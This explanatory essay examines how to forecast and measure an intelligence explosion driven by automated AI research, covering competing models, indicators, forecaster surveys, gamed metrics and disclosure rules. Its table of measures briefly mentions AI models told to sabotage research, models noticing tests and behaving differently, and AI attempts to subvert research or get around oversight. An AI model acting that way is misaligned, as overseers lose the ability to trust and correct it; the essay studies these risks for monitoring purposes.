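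Each explanation implies a different, testable prediction, though. If poor software caused AI's trouble with computer use, the same model should do much better with new software. If AI is only learning tasks that are easy to grade, its success on a random sample of researchers' real tasks should keep falling further behind its test scores. If that success instead stays a year behind the test scores, there is probably no barrier to progress on real tasks, at least not yet.

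A rule of probability also limits how much anyone can explain away. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates a person would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(explosion) = P(success) × P(explosion given success) + P(failure) × P(explosion given failure)

Suppose someone gives an explosion a 30% chance and thinks agents have a 50% chance of succeeding at open-ended research next year. If success would raise the estimate to 40%, failure has to lower it to 20%. Raising it to 40% after a success but leaving it at 30% after a failure would be inconsistent.

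### Seven observations

Toner and colleagues list indicators to watch but don't say what each model predicts for each one. The predictions below follow from the models' definitions, and some are debatable. A leading sign appears before the change in research it warns of, while a trailing sign appears during or after the change.

| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Bottleneck | Expanding work | Timing |
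|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' success at open-ended projects that take people months | Soon passes people's | Improves, then levels off | Stays low if judgement is the bottleneck | High for familiar kinds of project, low for new ones | Leading |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | Approaches 100% | May also approach 100% | Stops well short | High for old tasks, lower once new ones count | Trailing |
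| Share of experimental computing power spent on AI-designed experiments | Approaches 100% | May also get very high | Levels off | High for familiar kinds of experiment | Trailing |
| New kinds of human work | AI soon takes them over | Few | Few, as people keep the same old tasks | Keep appearing | Trailing |
| Progress per unit of computing power | Keeps speeding up | Speeds up, then slows | Speeds up, then holds steady | Fast while people can keep up | Trailing |
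| Number of human researchers | Falls, perhaps very late | May fall | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Trailing |
| Gap between a company's internal and public models | Widens | Narrows | Changes little | Changes little | Trailing |

Progress per unit of computing power is a much better way to distinguish an explosion from a fizzle than the share of tasks that AI leads. That share gets the most attention, but it can't be used to distinguish the two because AI might do nearly all the research in both. Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability for each model.

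| | Explosion | Fizzle | Bottleneck | Expanding work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes to lead 80% of research tasks | 90% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that software progress speeds up three years in a row | 80% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of the model if AI leads 80% of tasks | 33% | 30% | 15% | 22% |
| Probability of the model if software progress keeps speeding up | 53% | 7% | 13% | 27% |
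| Probability of the model if both happen | 64% | 7% | 7% | 21% |

The last row assumes that the two observations are independent within each model. Even then, the expanding-work model still has about a fifth of the probability. To rule it out, an observer would have to know whether people are still finding new things to do.

Measuring how researchers' work has changed requires a list of the tasks they did before. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a new way for Epoch AI and others to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. With a similar list for AI research, a company could record each year which tasks people had handed over and which had been added. Without one, a researcher who now spends half the week checking agents' work might report doing "research" as before.

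Progress per unit of computing power can mislead too. Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it shows how little computing power a company needs to reach a given level of performance, but not the highest level it can reach. The computing power needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. An observer needs to track both, because in that case a chart of efficiency would suggest an explosion while a chart of the best scores would suggest a fizzle.

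The number of researchers a company employs is a poor guide to how close it is to full automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each person can direct more AI. Companies might therefore keep hiring researchers until they no longer need any. The gap between a company's internal and public models is also ambiguous, since safety concerns or a shortage of chips may delay a release.

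Success at open-ended projects is probably the most useful of the seven observations, because it is the only leading indicator and bears directly on whether judgement is a lasting bottleneck. But success wouldn't rule out a fizzle, because AI could become an excellent researcher in a field where discoveries are running out.

### Signs that come too late

Toner and colleagues sort tests of AI research ability into four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Kirgis and colleagues have since tested parts of both in shadow evaluations, but on only two papers.

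Full automation requires all four rungs, and evidence about the highest may appear only shortly before AI reaches it. As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. If engineering took three years and experiments took one, ideas might come soon. But the method is rough, because a program can grade much of the work on the lower rungs and little on the upper ones.

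Another problem with trailing signs, which Chan and colleagues describe, is that automating the last human task could transform the pace of research while barely changing the measures. By Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the work from 0% to 50% can at most double the pace, while raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. On a chart of AI's share, the first change would look much larger than the second.

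Slow reporting makes this worse. If a company reports every six months and takes two months to prepare its figures, the latest figures can be eight months old. At twice the historical pace of progress, eight-month-old figures are out of date by 16 months of normal progress, and at ten times the historical pace, by almost seven years.

The workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible, but not on how likely it was. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few effects outside the company until the new systems went into use. In that case, signs in the wider economy would come last. They might come even later if AI that excels at AI research needs a lot of new data to learn other jobs, but governments would then have more time to respond.

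### Fourteen measures and how to game them

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research and its effects.

| Source | What to measure | One way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; results of people, AI and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; computing power needed to reach a given level | Models may notice that they are in a test and behave differently |
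| Surveys | Staff's estimates of uplift; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may leave out savings on tasks they no longer see as theirs |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Checks designed for human mistakes may miss AI's |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | People may approve everything without looking |

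Several of these observations concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They would matter under all four models, because agents can produce mistakes faster than people find them, but they don't show which model is right.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together, since one can make up for another's weakness. For instance, a company may use more computing power to run AI internally just because the whole company is growing. Comparing internal use with customer use helps separate growth from automation.

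A measure can stop working once a company has something to gain or lose by it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose stricter rules apply to any company where AI leads more than 30% of research tasks, and AI leads 40 of the 100 tasks at one company. If the company splits each of the 60 tasks led by people into two, AI leads 40 of 160 tasks, or 25%, and the company escapes the rules without changing how it does research. It could also have a person formally approve each of the AI agents' plans and call the work human-led.

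Chan and colleagues expect companies to advertise strong test results and leave out weak ones, but also to understate automation if they fear that the government will intervene. Reported figures can also change after a new rule because the work itself has changed. In September, Anthropic published figures on how much research AI leads, how well people oversee agents and how it uses its computing power, and it expects these numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down. An outside evaluator would have to look at the work itself to tell whether it had slowed or had only been relabelled.

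A measure can also miss the change it is meant to detect. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested them as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model has been through only the first stage of training. Perplexity is precise and fairly easy to compare over time, but it leaves out everything companies do after that stage, including the training in reasoning that probably caused the speed-up of 2024. If automated research improves mainly the later stages, perplexity could fall at its usual rate throughout an explosion.

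### What would change forecasters' minds

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups of forecasters which results would change their estimates. One group was 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The other was 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting on general subjects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports the findings.

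The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR defined a tripling as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years.

| | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
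|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Conditioning on AI's success at open-ended research shrinks the gap between superforecasters and experts from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecast. Theirs rises from 8% to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' ratio is about 1.03, so they treated that success as almost no evidence.

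Perhaps the experts already expected that success. If they thought it 80% likely, the rule for averaging estimates implies that even a failure would lower their 20% only to 18%, though medians need not follow the rule exactly. Open-ended projects would then be a good test of the superforecasters' view but not of the experts'. But the experts said they would think a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical even then.

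Neither group expected to learn much from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. Many participants already thought AI would beat people on it by 2027, so that result was likely whether or not progress tripled.

The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow, and observations inside AI companies can't settle that dispute. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even on the assumption that progress became ten times as fast. The experts mostly took a tripling of the speed of progress to mean that AI would match people in general, while many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent extreme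 effects.

The study is only suggestive, because it had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls it a pilot and acknowledges that the experts weren't representative of their field. It is still one of the few attempts to find out in advance what evidence people would accept. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't resolve the main question, because it uses a different measure and a different baseline period.

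### Fixing predictions in advance

People who interpret data only after seeing it can nearly always find a reading that suits them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Someone could choose a method near the bottom of that range to argue that nothing had changed, or one near the top to argue that an explosion was under way. METR disclosed the range, but its next estimate would be more informative if it chose its main method before seeing the data.

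A written forecast also lets readers measure how far off someone's expectations were. Without one, anyone can claim afterwards to have expected roughly what happened. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. METR's central estimate of about 2 is well above that, though the bottom of its range, 1.3 to 3, meets the top of his.

A threshold's wording needs as much care as its number. METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but disagreed with the company about whether its mid-July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. If two organisations can disagree about this after seeing much the same evidence, the threshold's definition leaves too much to judgement.

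A useful prediction would fix at least the following:

- what to measure, on which tasks and with which models;
- how to analyse the results, including what to do with missing data;
- the date, and who will decide the outcome;
- the probability of each result under each model;
- how much each result would change the forecaster's estimate of an explosion.

For example, two forecasters could agree to give ten unpublished research questions to the best agents available in December 2027, with a fixed budget, and have the original researchers grade the agents' papers blind alongside papers by people. One forecaster might expect at least five of the agents' papers to be accepted, and the other at most one. They would also have to agree now that neither can excuse a wrong forecast by pointing to a better scaffold or a newer model, or else specify how many extra months that would allow.

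Some current forecasts are specific enough to test. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). The midpoint of that range is 50%, whereas a critic might say 5%. If such AI arrives in time, the result favours the group's midpoint over the critic's figure by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the critic by only about 2 to 1 (0.95 / 0.5). One missed deadline should therefore reduce confidence in the group, but by much less than a success should reduce confidence in the critic.

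A forecast by METR bears more directly on the four models. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. A clear slowdown before November 2027 that nobody chose would support the fizzle or the bottleneck model. METR isn't confident in this forecast, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the forecast, so outsiders can check it only by waiting to see whether progress slows.

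### Who can get the data

Sarma and colleagues' October report for RAND found that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. A company could work out all three from its own records, and at least two are among the most informative things an outsider could know.

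Existing laws require companies to disclose little of the evidence that would tell the rival views apart. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but they can do this without saying how much research their models do. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its AI Act requires some companies to disclose the computing power they use for training. Toner and colleagues judge that the code and SB 53 reveal little about how automated research is progressing. They add that the AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with such models.

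One option is for companies to give governments detailed figures privately and publish general ones. The US government could collect the private figures through voluntary agreements with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or possibly compel companies to provide them under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Better protection for whistleblowers would help in extreme cases, because most existing laws protect only people who report something illegal, and a dangerous speed-up in AI research might not be illegal.

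Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. Workshop participants with government experience said that companies were often willing to share information informally. Strict rules could give company lawyers more say over what to share, and could fix in law measures that soon go out of date. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially and publish only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but it could hide a sharp speedup at a single company, which is the most important case. If one of four companies triples its pace of progress and the others don't change, the average rises by only 50%.

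Outside evaluators can see more than any law now requires, but they can't always publish it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. It published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Full publication wouldn't have ended the argument, because the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against its safety policy. If that analysis uses the same measures as METR, readers will be able to see where the two disagree.

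In a letter published on 30 November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the pace of automated research. According to Inc. Russia, they think automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027, but they are very uncertain because shortages of computing power and data, or AI's trouble with ambiguous results, could slow it down. They also note that many of the figures are AI companies' own estimates, and that these companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn of new abilities late.

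The institute plans to publish draft standards within weeks. They will cover monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research and managing risks. The standards will be voluntary, so their value will depend on whether companies with something to hide also adopt them. AISI's technical primer, published the same day as the letter, is meant to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track progress. It also warns that progress could outpace efforts to measure what new models can do.

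Burnham wants independent checks on whether developers manage their risks well, and hopes for a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency next year. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the leaders' summit is due in November 2027, and that Burnham accepts the world has to move faster than that. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by the end of December 2027.
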